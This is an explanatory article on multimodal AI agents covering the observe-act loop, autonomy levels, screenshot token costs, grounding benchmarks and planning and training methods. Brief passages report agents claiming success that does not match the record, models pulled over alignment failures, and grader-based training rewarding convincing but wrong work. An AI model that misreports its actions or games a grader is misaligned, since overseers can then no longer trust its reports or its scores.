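# Multimodal AI agents: how they see, plan and act, and how far they are from running a company, doing science or planning a city

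## What separates an agent from a chatbot

A multimodal AI agent is a computer system that takes in images, text and other signals, chooses a step towards a goal, carries it out with software or a machine, and looks at the result before choosing the next step. A chatbot answers each message with text or media and changes nothing outside the conversation. Both usually run on a large language model, a program that has learned from enormous amounts of text to predict what comes next. Many of these models are now multimodal, meaning each can take in several kinds of data, such as text, images, audio and video. The same model can power a chatbot or an agent, so the difference lies in what surrounds the model and what happens to its output.

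The word "agent" has no settled definition. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) reports that computer scientists have used it in different ways since the 1970s, and the leading companies still differ. OpenAI defines agents by what they achieve, as systems that "independently accomplish tasks on your behalf". Anthropic requires the model to direct its own process and its own use of tools. An older definition, from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook, covers anything that perceives its environment through sensors and acts on it through effectors, as recounted in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025). That includes a thermostat, and arguably a chatbot too, if a reply on a screen counts as an action. It is more useful to define an agent narrowly, as a model that runs in a loop in which it observes, chooses an action, hands the action over for execution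 and observes the result.

### The loop

Write g for the goal, say "file this expense claim". At step t the environment, meaning everything outside the agent that matters for the task, is in some state s_t. For an office task the state includes the contents of databases, files and windows. The agent does not see s_t. It receives an observation o_t, perhaps a screenshot, which shows a small part of it. All that the agent has observed and done so far makes up the history:

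h_t = (o_0, a_0, o_1, a_1, …, o_t)

The agent then draws an action a_t from its policy π, a rule that gives each possible action a probability in the light of the history and the goal:

a_t ~ π(a_t | h_t, g)

The action changes the environment, with some element of chance, and the new state gives rise to a new observation:

s_{t+1} ~ P(s_{t+1} | s_t, a_t)

o_{t+1} ~ O(o_{t+1} | s_{t+1})

The cycle repeats until the agent ends it or reaches a limit on steps, time or money. It has the basic structure of a partially observable Markov decision process, but the goal is stated in words rather than as a numerical reward.

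The agent chooses each action a_t from its action space, which may include clicks, keystrokes, code, calls to other programs or the movements of a robot arm. A language model by itself only produces output such as "click at this point". The harness is the software around the model that turns this output into actions, feeds the model observations and manages its memory.

Memory needs managing because every model has a context window, the amount of text and image data it can consider at once. In a long task h_t outgrows the window, so the model works from whatever selection or summary the harness supplies. GPT-5.4, which OpenAI released in March 2026, experimentally accepts up to a million tokens (words or pieces of words) inside Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, but The Decoder's *OpenAI launches GPT-5.4 Thinking and Pro combining coding, reasoning, and computer use* warns that too much or imprecise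 context still tends to make the model less reliable. Changes outside the model can also help. Developers used to load the full description of every tool into the prompt. With GPT-5.4, OpenAI introduced a feature that supplies a short list of tools and lets the model fetch full descriptions as needed. OpenAI says this cut token use by 47 percent over 250 test tasks, with no loss of accuracy.

So π describes the model and the harness together. Change either one and the agent behaves differently.

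The same notation describes a chatbot as a limiting case. Its history contains only messages, its action space contains only replies, and those replies leave the state unchanged (s_{t+1} = s_t) unless a person acts on them.

### One receipt, two systems

Suppose an employee wants her employer to reimburse a restaurant bill for 48.60 euros, dated 03/04/2026. She gives a chatbot a photograph of the receipt, and it returns only a few lines of text with the amount, the restaurant, a suggested category and perhaps a note that the date could mean 3 April or 4 March. She enters the figures on the company's expense site herself, so she has a fair chance of noticing if the chatbot misread 48.60 as 43.60.

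Now she gives the same photograph to an agent that can use her browser.

| Step | What the agent observes | What it does | What changes outside the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The photograph | Opens the expense site | Nothing of consequence |
| 1 | A login page | Enters her stored password | A session opens in her name |
| 2 | An empty form | Types amount, date and category | A draft claim exists |
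| 3 | An empty attachment box | Uploads the photograph | The company holds a copy of the file |
| 4 | A completed form | Clicks "Submit" | A claim enters the finance department's queue |
| 5 | A frozen page, no confirmation | Has to choose | Depends on the choice |

The last row shows why it matters that the agent sees o_t and never s_t. A frozen page can look the same whether or not the claim arrived. If the first click worked and the agent clicks "Submit" again, the employee will have claimed the same dinner twice. A careful agent would first open the list of past claims, an action worth taking just for the observation it provides.

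The chatbot returned only text, whereas the agent changes a record in the company's system. The agent usually also returns text about the change, but that text can fail to match the record. For example, it may report a successful submission when the queue contains no claim or contains two claims.

An agent's mistakes take effect directly, whereas someone has to act on a chatbot's mistakes before they can hurt anyone. An agent might send the wrong file to an employer or make a false statement about a date in an employee's name. Feng and colleagues also point out two security risks: a break-in can do more damage when agents store passwords and other credentials, and greater autonomy gives attackers more places to try.

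The receipt also serves to explain how researchers grade agents. Say that a correct claim has five requirements: right amount, right date, right category, receipt attached, submitted exactly once. In a test with N tasks, let task i have m_i requirements, of which the agent meets k_i. The full-completion score, also called the binary score, is the share of tasks in which the agent met every requirement:

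full completion = (1/N) Σ [k_i = m_i]

where the bracket counts 1 if the equation holds and 0 if it does not. The partial-credit score is the average share of requirements met:

partial credit = (1/N) Σ (k_i / m_i)

An agent's percentage score means little unless the reader knows whether it measures partial credit or full completion. An agent that files ten claims with one wrong detail in each scores 80 percent on partial credit and zero on full completion. Another that files six claims perfectly and never starts the other four scores 60 percent on both. Partial credit ranks the first agent higher, but most finance departments would rather have the second, because its failures are easy to find, whereas all ten of the first agent's claims need checking.

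### A difference of degree

Many systems fall between a plain chatbot and an agent that operates a browser. A chatbot that runs one web search before it answers, for example, completes one turn of the loop. Lassiter and Bent therefore treat "agenticness" as a quantity with five dimensions, using a framework from earlier work by Bent. Environmental interaction is how well a system understands and affects its surroundings. Learning and adaptation is its ability to improve and to modify its behaviour. Autonomy is operation without outside guidance, and goal-directed behaviour is the ability to form, understand and achieve objectives. Temporal coherence is the consistency of memory, context and intent over time.

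A system can be strong on one of these five dimensions and weak on another. The expense agent, for example, interacts with its environment a good deal but may learn nothing from one claim to the next. Lassiter and Bent note that people use "agent" for a system that calls a tool, a system that pursues a multi-step objective and a system that adapts over time, though each calls for a different test. The dimensions help distinguish these systems, but they don't set a threshold for what counts as an agent, and there is probably no principled place to put one.

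A single product, or even a single conversation, can mix chatbot and agent behavior. An assistant with tools must decide for each message whether to answer or to act. Lassiter and Bent describe a tool-use benchmark by Vyatkin and colleagues that counts a response as correct if the task needed no tool and the model called none.

Users also have trouble with the mixture. The same survey reports a study by Shome and colleagues in which people were unsure what an agent could do, what to type and when to take over. Some hesitated to send a prompt because they could not tell how far the system would go. The researchers call this "prompt gambling". The hesitation makes sense only when the software can act, because the worst outcome of a badly worded request to a chatbot is usually a bad answer.

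### How much the user still does

Scales of autonomy predate language models. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for sorting organisations' in-house agents by risk, traces them back to Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale for the remote control of undersea equipment. It cites the levels of driving automation as an example of a scale that became a basis for regulation. For AI agents, it adopts the five levels that Feng and colleagues proposed in 2025.

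Those levels rest on a distinction between agency and autonomy. Agency is the capacity to form an intention and carry it out, and it grows with the tools a system has. Autonomy is the extent to which developers designed the system to operate without its user. A program that runs unsupervised in the background all day but can only call a calculator has little agency and a lot of autonomy. If a program has a browser, a code interpreter and a file system but keeps asking its user for feedback, it has a lot of agency and little autonomy.

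Feng and colleagues sketch how a hypothetical computer-using agent would work at each level of autonomy, keeping its tools and request the same so that only autonomy varies. The request is to explain the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022.

| Level | The user's role | What the agent does with the request | What the user can still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Suggests searches, summarises on demand, completes code | Plans and directs everything |
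| 2 | Collaborator | Drafts a plan and does the parts the user hands over | Edits the plan, shares the work, takes over at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | Plans and does the research, asks for preferences and expertise | Comments, asks for changes, pauses the work |
| 4 | Approver | Works alone until it meets a login, a missing key or a step that needs sign-off | Approves, refuses, supplies credentials |
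| 5 | Observer | Produces the whole report, with code and figures | Reads the activity log or switches the agent off |

An expense agent that fills in the form and waits for the user's approval before it clicks "Submit" is at level 4. The same model at level 1 would do little more than the chatbot did. Feng and colleagues place Operator, a computer-using agent from OpenAI, at level 2, which is lower than the way companies talk about autonomous products would suggest.

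The difference between levels 4 and 5 is smaller than it looks. A person who approves everything by reflex provides no check, and Feng and colleagues acknowledge that if one simple approval lets a level 4 agent do what a level 5 agent does alone, the risks are similar. An agent told to ask before "consequential" steps also has to recognise them, and a click on a frozen page may not look consequential even when it is.

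The scale describes well who holds which controls, but the proposed test for placing an agent on it is less convincing. An evaluator first runs the agent on a set of tasks with no help. If its accuracy falls below a chosen threshold, the evaluator adds approvals, then consultation, and so on until it passes, and the amount of help determines the level. A poor agent built never to ask anyone for anything is highly autonomous by the scale's definition. Under the test, though, it fails alone, passes only with help, and is placed at level 2 or 3. A higher threshold would place it lower still. The test therefore measures competence at least as much as design, two things the scale was meant to keep separate.

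### From plugins to built-in computer use

In 2023 OpenAI gave ChatGPT "plugins", which connected it to web search and outside services such as Gmail. In such a system, the model writes a request in a fixed format, and the harness recognises and runs it. The plugins failed. "It didn't work at all because the models weren't ready," said Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI cofounder envisions "almost no interface" future where nobody learns software anymore*.

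Such tool calls are also limited because somebody has to build a connection for each service, however good the model is. Computer use avoids this. The model receives a screenshot and returns mouse movements and keystrokes, so in principle it can operate any program a person can. By June 2025, Feng and colleagues could cite computer-using models from Anthropic and OpenAI, and could list Operator, Cognition's Devin and Google's Deep Research among the agents that companies had released. However, The Decoder reported that ChatGPT's agent mode worked unreliably and that few people used it.

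GPT-5.4 was OpenAI's first general model with computer use built in. It combined coding, reasoning and operating a desktop, which OpenAI had previously split across separate models and modes. OpenAI offered it in ChatGPT, in Codex and to outside developers. On OSWorld-Verified, a test of desktop tasks, it scored 75.0 percent, compared with 72.4 percent for the human comparison group. Around the same time, OpenAI was planning to combine chat, coding and browsing in a single "superapp", which Brockman confirmed to Kantrowitz in *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*.

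GPT-6 Astra followed in September 2026. OpenAI's announcement, "GPT-6 Astra", offered it to ChatGPT subscribers and to developers who put their own software around it. About a month later, OpenAI was also selling Dots, an "always-on" agent that runs on Astra and comes with the Pro subscription, according to Mowshowitz's *AI #188*. A subscriber can chat with Astra in one window and leave an agent running on Astra in another, which illustrates the point about the whole system. Mowshowitz's *AI #191* groups Anthropic's counterpart, Claude Duet, with Dots and Muse as "proactive" agents. These products stretch the definitions a little further, because a chatbot waits for a message and even Feng's level 5 agent starts from a request, whereas a proactive agent may begin work that nobody asked for that day.

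OpenAI has released a newer model than Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, which it pitched as approaching Astra's quality at a much lower price. It pulled the planned GPT-6.1 Astra over what Mowshowitz calls alignment failures, meaning the model did not behave as its developers intended.

Brockman says he is aiming for a persistent agent with "almost no interface" that people can hand their digital chores to. The Decoder judged that Codex was still very far from an invisible interface and that the models were still too unreliable. It also noted that Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft had each set up a company to send staff into businesses and help them adopt the technology.

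### Was chat the wrong frame?

John Schulman co-founded OpenAI, led the training work behind ChatGPT and is now chief scientist at Thinking Machines, another AI company. In September 2026 he asked publicly why artificial general intelligence (AGI) still seems far off if chat models are already superhuman. AGI is roughly a system that matches people across the whole range of intellectual work. According to daily.dev's *ChatGPT co-inventor says chat models were never going to get us to AGI*, he answered that chat was the wrong frame from the start, because getting better at conversation does not automatically produce general intelligence. The article, dated 15 September, is unsigned and does not quote him, so its wording may well be blunter than his.

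He made a narrower claim on the record that same month. Speaking to Patel (2026) in *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*, he described a cycle in which people greet each new model as AGI, then find after a month or so that it "starts to feel dumb". He said every model catches up with people in some areas, but the work then gets stuck where the model's judgement is worse or it cannot check itself well enough. Even if a model writes far more code than a person, it does not make that person a hundred times more productive.

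In a chat, the user judges and checks the model's work. She reads each reply, discards it if it is bad and asks again, so a model can be excellent in conversation and still poor at noticing its own errors. When the model has to act on its own output for fifty steps, no user is there to discard the bad results.

In April, Brockman had taken what sounds like the opposite position. He told Kantrowitz that there had been a debate about how far text models could go, and that OpenAI had answered it: "it is going to go to AGI". He was not replying to Schulman, and the two claims are compatible, because Brockman was defending the language model as a technology, while Schulman, as reported, was criticising conversation as the thing to train for. There is some evidence for both views. OpenAI developed computer use from the same line of general models that sits behind ChatGPT, which suggests that the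 technology could still work with a different aim. The company's products have since moved towards agents, which suggests that the aim did need to change. "Detour", the word in the daily.dev account, still seems too strong, because an agent has to take its goal in ordinary language and ask when the goal is unclear, and training for chat is a large part of how models learned to do that.

In the same conversation with Patel, Schulman guessed that AI might surpass the best human experts at all cognitive work on a computer in three to four years, as 张 reports in *我们距离RSI还有多远？* ("How far are we from RSI?", where RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI that builds better AI). He expected people to hold on longest to specifying the goal, which is g in the notation above. Beren Millidge, the chief technology officer of the AI company Zyphra, thought this might also be the hardest part to automate,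 because a system that drives itself has to keep proposing a goal, pursuing it, judging the result and proposing the next one for a long time without going off course.

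## How the system sees: screens, documents and video

In the expense example, the agent's observation o_t was a photograph or a screenshot. A language model computes with vectors (lists of numbers), each of which normally stands for a word or part of a word. So software has to turn a picture into vectors of the same kind before the model can use it.

It starts by cutting the picture into small squares called patches. Anthropic's *Vision*, a guide for developers who send images to the company's Claude models, gives the current patch size as 28 by 28 pixels. Every pixel has three colour values, so a patch holds 2,352 numbers. In the usual design, a separate neural network called a vision encoder turns each patch into a vector that reflects what the patch shows, what surrounds it and where it lies in the picture. A further layer gives these vectors the same length as the word vectors. The model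 then receives a single sequence

(v_1, v_2, …, v_N, w_1, w_2, …, w_M)

in which the v's come from patches and the w's from text. To produce an output such as "click at (1400, 700)", the model weighs all of these vectors against one another, so the word "Submit" in the instruction can draw on the patches that show the button.

Developers build such models in two ways. The cheaper way is to take a finished language model, attach a vision encoder that has already learned to match pictures with captions, and train the two together briefly. Captions rarely include an object's exact position or an exact count of many objects, so an encoder trained on them may discard details that an agent needs. The other way is to train one model on text, images and other data together from an early stage, so that mistakes on visual tasks lead to changes throughout the network. This should produce better vision,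 but that is hard to check because companies publish little about how they build their leading models.

### What a screenshot costs

Each patch vector takes up a place in the context window, just as a text token does. A picture W pixels wide and H pixels high, with patches p pixels across, costs

N = ⌈W / p⌉ × ⌈H / p⌉

tokens, where the brackets mean rounding up. A 1920 by 1080 screenshot in 28-pixel patches costs 69 × 39 = 2,691 tokens, which is also the figure Anthropic gives for Claude 4.7 and later models. OpenAI uses 32-pixel patches and multiplies the count by 1.2 for GPT-6 Astra. The same screenshot there comes to 2,040 patches and a bill for 2,448 tokens.

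A task of 318 steps with one screenshot per step produces 855,738 tokens of images, most of a million-token context window. The harness also normally resends the history at each step, so the model processes the first screenshot 318 times, the second 317 times, and so on, for a total of about 136 million tokens. At the 4 dollars per million that Anthropic charges for input to Claude Opus 5.5, that would cost about 546 dollars, compared with 3.42 dollars if the model read each screenshot once. The real bill would be lower because providers charge less for repeated input that they have stored. Even so, harnesses usually keep only the last few screenshots and drop, shrink or summarise the rest. An invoice number that an agent saw at step 12 may therefore be gone from its context by step 200 unless it was written down.

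Shrinking an image also removes detail. Older Claude models accept at most 1,568 tokens per image, so a 1920 by 1080 screenshot shrinks to 1456 by 819 pixels, and a 24-pixel icon in it shrinks to about 18. An A4 page scanned at 130 dots per inch is 1075 by 1520 pixels, which also exceeds the limit. It shrinks to 924 by 1307, which can make fine print unreadable.

A harness that shrinks a screenshot also has to convert the coordinates of the model's click back to the real screen. Anthropic's *Coordinates and bounding boxes* warns developers against calculating the new size from the maximum edge length of 1,568 pixels, because the token limit usually applies first. Suppose a harness shrinks a screenshot from 1,920 pixels wide to 1,456, and the model correctly finds a button 1,400 pixels from the left of the smaller image. On the real screen, the button is at 1400 × 1920/1456 ≈ 1,846. If the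 harness assumes the smaller image is 1,568 pixels wide, it clicks at 1,714 instead, 132 pixels too far left. In the log, this would look as if the model had misjudged the button's position.

Each frame of a video uses as many tokens as a still image of the same size. Ten minutes at one full-size frame per second would take 600 × 2,691 tokens, or about 1.6 million. Shrinking each frame to 640 by 360 pixels cuts this to about 180,000 but makes small text illegible. Sampling also loses whatever happens between frames. Anthropic's image interface reads only the first frame of an animation. Similarly, a computer-using agent that takes one screenshot per step has no record of an error message that appears and fades between two screenshots.

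### Hitting the right button

Grounding means linking a description such as "the Save button" to an exact place on a screen or in a scene. A model can recognise a button and still click beside it, so researchers test grounding separately from whole tasks. *GUI-Lens* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard set-up. The model receives a screenshot and an instruction, and returns one point. The answer is correct if the point falls inside a box that people have already drawn around the target.

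The best-known tests of this kind are the ScreenSpot family. *Learning from Reliable Negatives* (2026) reports that the original has 1,272 instructions for mobile, desktop and web screens. ScreenSpot-V2 has the same number, with labeling errors corrected. ScreenSpot-Pro is harder, with 1,581 examples from high-resolution screens of professional software, where the targets are small and tightly packed. The *ScreenSpot-Pro Leaderboard* (2025) lists programs including AutoCAD, Photoshop, MATLAB and Excel, and its counts add up to 977 text targets and 604 icons.

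Small models score much lower on the hard version of ScreenSpot than on the easy one. *BiGrounder* (2026) reports that a model with 9 billion parameters, specially trained in grounding, scored 92.0 percent on ScreenSpot-V2 and 65.7 percent on the harder ScreenSpot-Pro. The largest models have nearly closed this gap. When ScreenSpot-Pro appeared, the best grounding model scored 18.9 percent on it. In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported that the model of the same name scored 92.7 percent without tools, compared with 76.9 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 87.3 percent for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. These are OpenAI's own figures, and each is the model's best score across all settings for how long it reasons.

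A score of 92.7 percent still leaves room for errors in a long task, so the last few points are worth gaining. If each click independently had that chance of landing, an agent would get through 20 clicks without a miss only 22 percent of the time. The real figure should be much better, because most everyday buttons are bigger than those in ScreenSpot-Pro and an agent can often notice a miss and try again.

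### A picture of the page or a list of its parts

An agent doesn't have to rely on pictures. A browser builds each page from a tree of elements, and operating systems keep a similar tree, called the accessibility tree, for the programs that read screens aloud to blind users. A harness can give the model this tree as text. On the expense site it might contain a line such as "button, Submit, disabled", and the model could choose the button by name with no need for coordinates. (It may also be able to skip the screen altogether and run code.)

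The list leaves out whatever the programmer did not label. It might describe the preview of the employee's receipt only as "image", so an agent could not use it to check whether the amount is 48.60 or 43.60. A chart, a map or a technical drawing may also appear as one blank element. The list doesn't always show which elements cover others, so it can include a button hidden by a pop-up window. A screenshot captures all of that but loses everything below the edge of the window, the addresses behind links and the exact characters of small text.

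Some harnesses build the list from the screenshot, using one program to read text and another to detect buttons and icons. This greatly helps models that see poorly. In results compiled by Fu and colleagues, such a list raises the ScreenSpot-Pro score of GPT-4o, a model from 2024, from 0.8 to 39.5 percent. But if the model may choose only from the list, it can't click anything the detector missed. Fu and colleagues show one such method missing a toolbar button, so their own system gives the model the list as a hint and lets it click anywhere. In a test on 300 examples, removing the hints lowered DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's score by 14 points and GPT-5.5's by only one, which could be chance. The list therefore seems to help less with finding things already on the screen as models improve. Models still need a list from another source to see what the screenshot doesn't contain.

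### Looking again

When a detail such as an icon is hard to make out, models can now send the harness a request to crop and enlarge that part of the picture, then process the enlarged view before answering. Researchers call this active looking.

In GUI-Lens, the model first picks a region of the screen that should contain the target. The harness marks the region on the screenshot, and the same model checks whether the target is in it. If so, the harness enlarges the region and the model chooses a smaller one, for up to eight rounds in most runs. If not, the search starts again from the full screen. Once the model proposes a click and confirms it in a second check, the harness converts the point back to full-screen coordinates.

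| Model | ScreenSpot-Pro, one look (%) | With repeated cropping (%) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 92.7 | – | OpenAI |
| Claude Fable 5 | 87.3 | – | OpenAI |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 76.9 | – | OpenAI |
| GPT-5.5 | 74.8 | 87.9 | Fu and colleagues |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 57.4 | 82.3 | Fu and colleagues |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 26.6 | 72.9 | Fu and colleagues |
| Gemma-4-31B | 7.5 | 69.5 | Fu and colleagues |

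Gemma gained so much because the service through which Fu and colleagues ran it shrank every screenshot to about 0.65 megapixels, and cropping restored the lost detail. *Your VLM Knows What to Inspect* (2026) reports similar evidence from a separate system, with which Qwen3-VL, an open model, gained 13.9 points and improved most on icons.

Accuracy can depend on whether the model chooses the crop itself. Several earlier methods enlarge the area around the model's first guess, so a bad guess can push the target out of view. One of them, ZoomClick, brought DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash to 58.6 percent, compared with 72.9 percent when the model could choose each region itself. On 300 examples with GPT-5.5, a version with at most two crops and no checking added about 10 points and took only 1.27 times as long.

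Better aim also seems to help agents complete whole tasks. On three groups of tasks from OSWorld, an agent that combined GUI-Lens with Claude Opus 4.7 scored 86.8 percent, while another agent with the same model scored 78.6. The two harnesses differ in other ways, so the gap can't be attributed to zooming alone. Fu and colleagues also find that the benefit shrinks as a model's unaided accuracy approaches 80 percent. GPT-6 Astra is already more accurate with a single look at the screen than GPT-5.5 is with cropping.

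Models that can run code can also use it to measure the picture. A short program can enlarge a corner, increase the contrast or count the separate patches of one shade of red. For some questions this works far better than looking, provided the model recognises when code is needed.

### What models still misread

A wrong answer about a picture may come from misreading the picture or from faulty reasoning. *Lost in Perception* (2026) criticises the usual science benchmarks for grading only the final answer, which doesn't distinguish between these errors. Researchers have several ways to separate them.

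One way to check whether a failure is visual is to change only the picture. Fu and colleagues tested GPT-6.1 Sol on a 23-pixel-square icon labelled "Chip planner". The model missed it in all three attempts, but hit it in all three when they enlarged the screenshot by 50 percent. The instruction and the reasoning it required were the same, so the failure must have been visual. The pattern held across eight models. Direct clicks succeeded 7 percent of the time on targets that covered less than half a patch, which share a vector with their surroundings, and about 60 percent of the time on targets of a full patch or more.

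Another approach is to ask questions that need almost no reasoning. In *HumanSightBench*, Su, Lin and colleagues (2026) collected 2,876 questions about still images, such as how many objects there are, where a line leads or what a label says. They kept only questions that three people, working separately, all answered correctly, so the human score is 100 percent by construction. They also removed questions that a model could answer from the text alone, and then those that were too easy for current models.

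GPT-6 Astra scored highest of eight models, with 65.6 percent. It did well at tracing lines (84.0 percent) and recognising mirror images (79.7 percent), less well at judging relative orientation (56.5 percent), and badly at counting (27.5 percent, still the best of any model). These scores are generous because a model gets credit if any of three attempts is right. If the attempts were independent, GPT-6 Astra's overall accuracy on a single attempt could be as low as 30 percent.

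The test exaggerates how often models fail in daily use, because its makers removed the easy questions. The people who took it could also zoom in, while the models could not. In one picture, a cartoon speech bubble contains the misspelled word "cirto", and all four models that Su and colleagues examined answered "grito", the correct spelling of the Spanish word for "shout", every time. This kind of mistake is serious for an agent that reads receipts, serial numbers or contracts, because the wrong answer looks more plausible than the right one. In another picture, which contains 106 rings of a given colour, GPT-6 Astra counted 56, then 78, then 121.

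*Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026), a more demanding benchmark of intuitive visual reasoning, sorts 8,573 failed attempts by 24 models according to cause. It attributes 53 percent to perception, 41 percent to latent inference (roughly, failing to work out what the picture implies but doesn't show) and only 5 percent to abstract reasoning. Such labels involve judgement, and the line between missing a clue and missing its meaning must often be blurry. Still, better abstract reasoning would apparently fix few of these errors. A second model might not catch them either, because where five or more models failed a task, typically 80 percent of them failed for the same reason.

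Anthropic and OpenAI acknowledge many of these weaknesses in their own guides. Anthropic describes Claude's coordinates and counts as approximate. OpenAI warns that its models may make mistakes with small text, rotated images, the difference between solid and dashed lines, and the positions of chess pieces. Neither these warnings nor HumanSightBench covers how well a model follows change over time. That is harder still, because the model has to match objects between frames and infer what happened in the gaps.

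### When the evidence is partly in pictures

When agents research a question on the open web, they may have to interpret images as part of a longer task. *Mr.LHDR* (Guo, Cao and colleagues, 2026) presents 102 questions, each with a short answer that depends on a chain of about 12 intermediate conclusions. At least one conclusion in every chain comes from an image, map, chart, video frame or other evidence beyond plain text. In one example, the system has to recognise a pictured phone as an iPhone 15 Pro Max, connect its titanium frame to the SR-71 spy plane, trace the plane through a flight museum to the Smithsonian Institution, and finally read a word on a shirt in a government video. If the system mistakes the phone for a Samsung, its search goes wrong from the first step.

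Guo and colleagues graded 25 systems, though not GPT-6 Astra. GPT-5.5 with web search did best, getting 43.1 percent of final answers right. Only 34.3 percent of its responses also stated every intermediate conclusion correctly, which is equivalent to a full-completion score. Its partial-credit score was 73.6 percent. If it had stated each conclusion correctly with that probability, independently of the others, it would have completed a chain of 12 less than 3 percent of the time. Its errors must therefore be concentrated in certain questions, perhaps because an early error ruins later steps or because some questions are harder.

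The researchers tested one open model, Qwen3-VL-235B, with and without the images to find out how much they mattered. With the images, its score rose from 21.6 to 34.2 percent on a measure that gives credit for a conclusion only if everything it depends on is also correct. The number of correct final answers rose from four to eight out of 102, too few to conclude much.

Gemini 3.1 Pro had no web search, only the question and its image, yet it gave 32 complete and correct responses, compared with 35 for GPT-5.5. With so few questions, the difference means little. But the result suggests that a model that interprets images well and has memorized many facts can answer many of these questions without doing the research, so the benchmark may measure browsing less than its designers intended.

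## How the system plans: from a goal to the next step

After reading the screen, an agent has to decide what to do. In the notation used for the expense claim, planning is everything the policy π does to get from the history h_t to the action a_t. Agents differ in how far ahead they plan before acting and in where the harness stores the plan.

### Four ways to plan

The simplest method, called ReAct (from "reasoning" and "acting"), alternates between the two. At each turn of the loop, the model takes in the goal and the history, writes a few sentences of reasoning and ends with one action. Because the agent commits to only one step at a time, it can respond to a surprise immediately. It typically fails by getting each step right but still missing the goal. *Planner Matters!* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that clicks correctly but never compares the options or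 applies the user's constraints.

An agent can also write a plan first and revise it along the way. In the system that Wu and colleagues built, a planner produces

P_t = Planner(g, o_t, M_t)

at every step. M_t is the relevant content of the agent's memory, and P_t holds the current plan together with the subgoal to work on next. A separate component, the actor, turns that subgoal into a click or a keystroke. A written plan keeps the constraints in view, but it can rest on assumptions that nobody has checked. Wu and colleagues also saw planners set poor subgoals, act too boldly or declare a task finished too early.

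In delegation, one agent divides the goal into subgoals and hands each to another agent, which has its own context window and sends back a short report. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation's paper on its benchmark of the same name, describes a harness called Arcgentica that works like this. Its top-level agent never interacts with the environment and receives only compressed summaries, so its context fills slowly. This approach can fail if a summary omits a detail that another agent needs. Two agents can also meet their own subgoals but together exceed a limit on the whole task, such as a budget.

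The last method is to look ahead with a world model, a learned model of what an action will cause. Zidan, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *World Models*, define it as a system with learned parameters θ that approximates

p_θ(s_{t+1}, o_{t+1}, r_t | s_t, a_t)

or the probability of the next state, the next observation and the reward r_t, given the current state and action. The agent estimates s_t from its history, simulates several sequences of actions and adds up the rewards it predicts for each. It then executes the first action of the best sequence, observes what really happened and simulates again. DeepMind's MuZero reached superhuman play in several games with a learned model and no access to the rules. Prediction errors compound, however, just as missed clicks do, so a long simulation soon becomes unreliable.

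### One business trip, two methods

Suppose an employee asks an agent to book a train and one night in a hotel for at most 200 euros in total. She would rather not leave early.

| Step | Reasoning interleaved with action | Written plan, revised |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Finds a train at 10:00 for 70 euros and one at 07:00 for 45 | Writes a plan: list trains, list hotels, choose a pair under 200 euros, then pay |
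| 2 | Reasons that she prefers the later train and that 70 is well within budget, and buys a non-refundable ticket | Lists both trains and buys nothing |
| 3 | Finds that the cheapest hotel room costs 140 euros | Finds the same room |
| 4 | Adds up the total: 210 euros | Rules out 70 + 140 and chooses 45 + 140 = 185 |
| 5 | Has to ask her for more money or waste the ticket | Finds the room has just gone, switches to one for 150 euros and books both for 195 |

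Each decision in the middle column was reasonable when the agent made it. A strong model might well have considered the hotel at step 2, but then it would have been planning within its reasoning, so the difference between the two methods is small. The written plan is also incomplete, because it doesn't specify which booking to pay for first. If the agent pays for the room and the early train then sells out, the employee has a hotel but no affordable way to reach it. A better plan would start with whichever booking she can cancel.

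### How a model learns to plan

Developers can use reinforcement learning to train a model to plan better. They let it attempt tasks, score the attempts and adjust the model to make the behaviour in the better ones more likely. This works best on verifiable tasks, those whose success a program can check, such as writing code that must pass a set of tests.

Wu and colleagues use a common method called Group Relative Policy Optimization. The model attempts the same task G times, and attempt i receives a reward r_i. Its advantage is

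A_i = (r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_G)) / std(r_1, …, r_G)

With four attempts, of which one succeeds (reward 1) and three fail (reward 0), the success has an advantage of about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58. Training then adjusts the model to increase

J = E[ρ_t A_t − β D_KL]

where A_t is the advantage of the attempt to which step t belongs, and ρ_t is the new probability of the plan at that step divided by its old probability. The term D_KL measures how far the model has drifted from a reference version, and β sets the penalty for drifting.

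If all four attempts fail, or all four succeed, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing about the task. The useful tasks are those the model completes some of the time, and these are harder to find among long tasks.

Every step in an attempt also receives the same advantage. If an agent wastes ten steps on a detour and then succeeds, training makes the detour more likely along with the good decisions. These errors average out over enough attempts, but a long task needs many more attempts than a short one. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that this way of assigning credit is coarse and suggest scoring individual steps as well.

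The signal is weakest when success takes a long time to show. A developer might be able to check a coding attempt in minutes, and so collect thousands of results a day. The results of a company strategy might take a year to appear, and by then competitors, customers and luck have all affected them. Judgement tasks are also difficult to train on, because only informed people can assess the quality of the work. Developers can ask another model to grade the attempts, but training then favours whatever that model scores highly, including work that is convincing but wrong. Wu and colleagues accept this risk. They have a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters give each finished attempt 1, 3 or 5 points, and use the most common of several votes as the reward.

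The *ARC-AGI-3* paper generalizes this, arguing that reasoning models can automate a field if they have enough knowledge of it and get exact feedback on whether they are right. Building that feedback costs money, so the paper predicts that companies will begin where automation is profitable.

### Which part needs the strong model?

Wu and colleagues also tried to find out how much planning matters compared with the rest of the agent. They split the work among a planner, an actor and a memory manager that retrieves summaries of past successes, then compared this arrangement with a single model on web tasks involving Amazon, Google Maps, Coursera and Allrecipes.

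| Model | Alone (%) | Planner and actor (%) | With memory manager (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 12.3 | 40.6 | 44.7 |
| GPT-4o | 20.4 | 44.2 | 47.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 36.0 | 40.7 | 43.6 |

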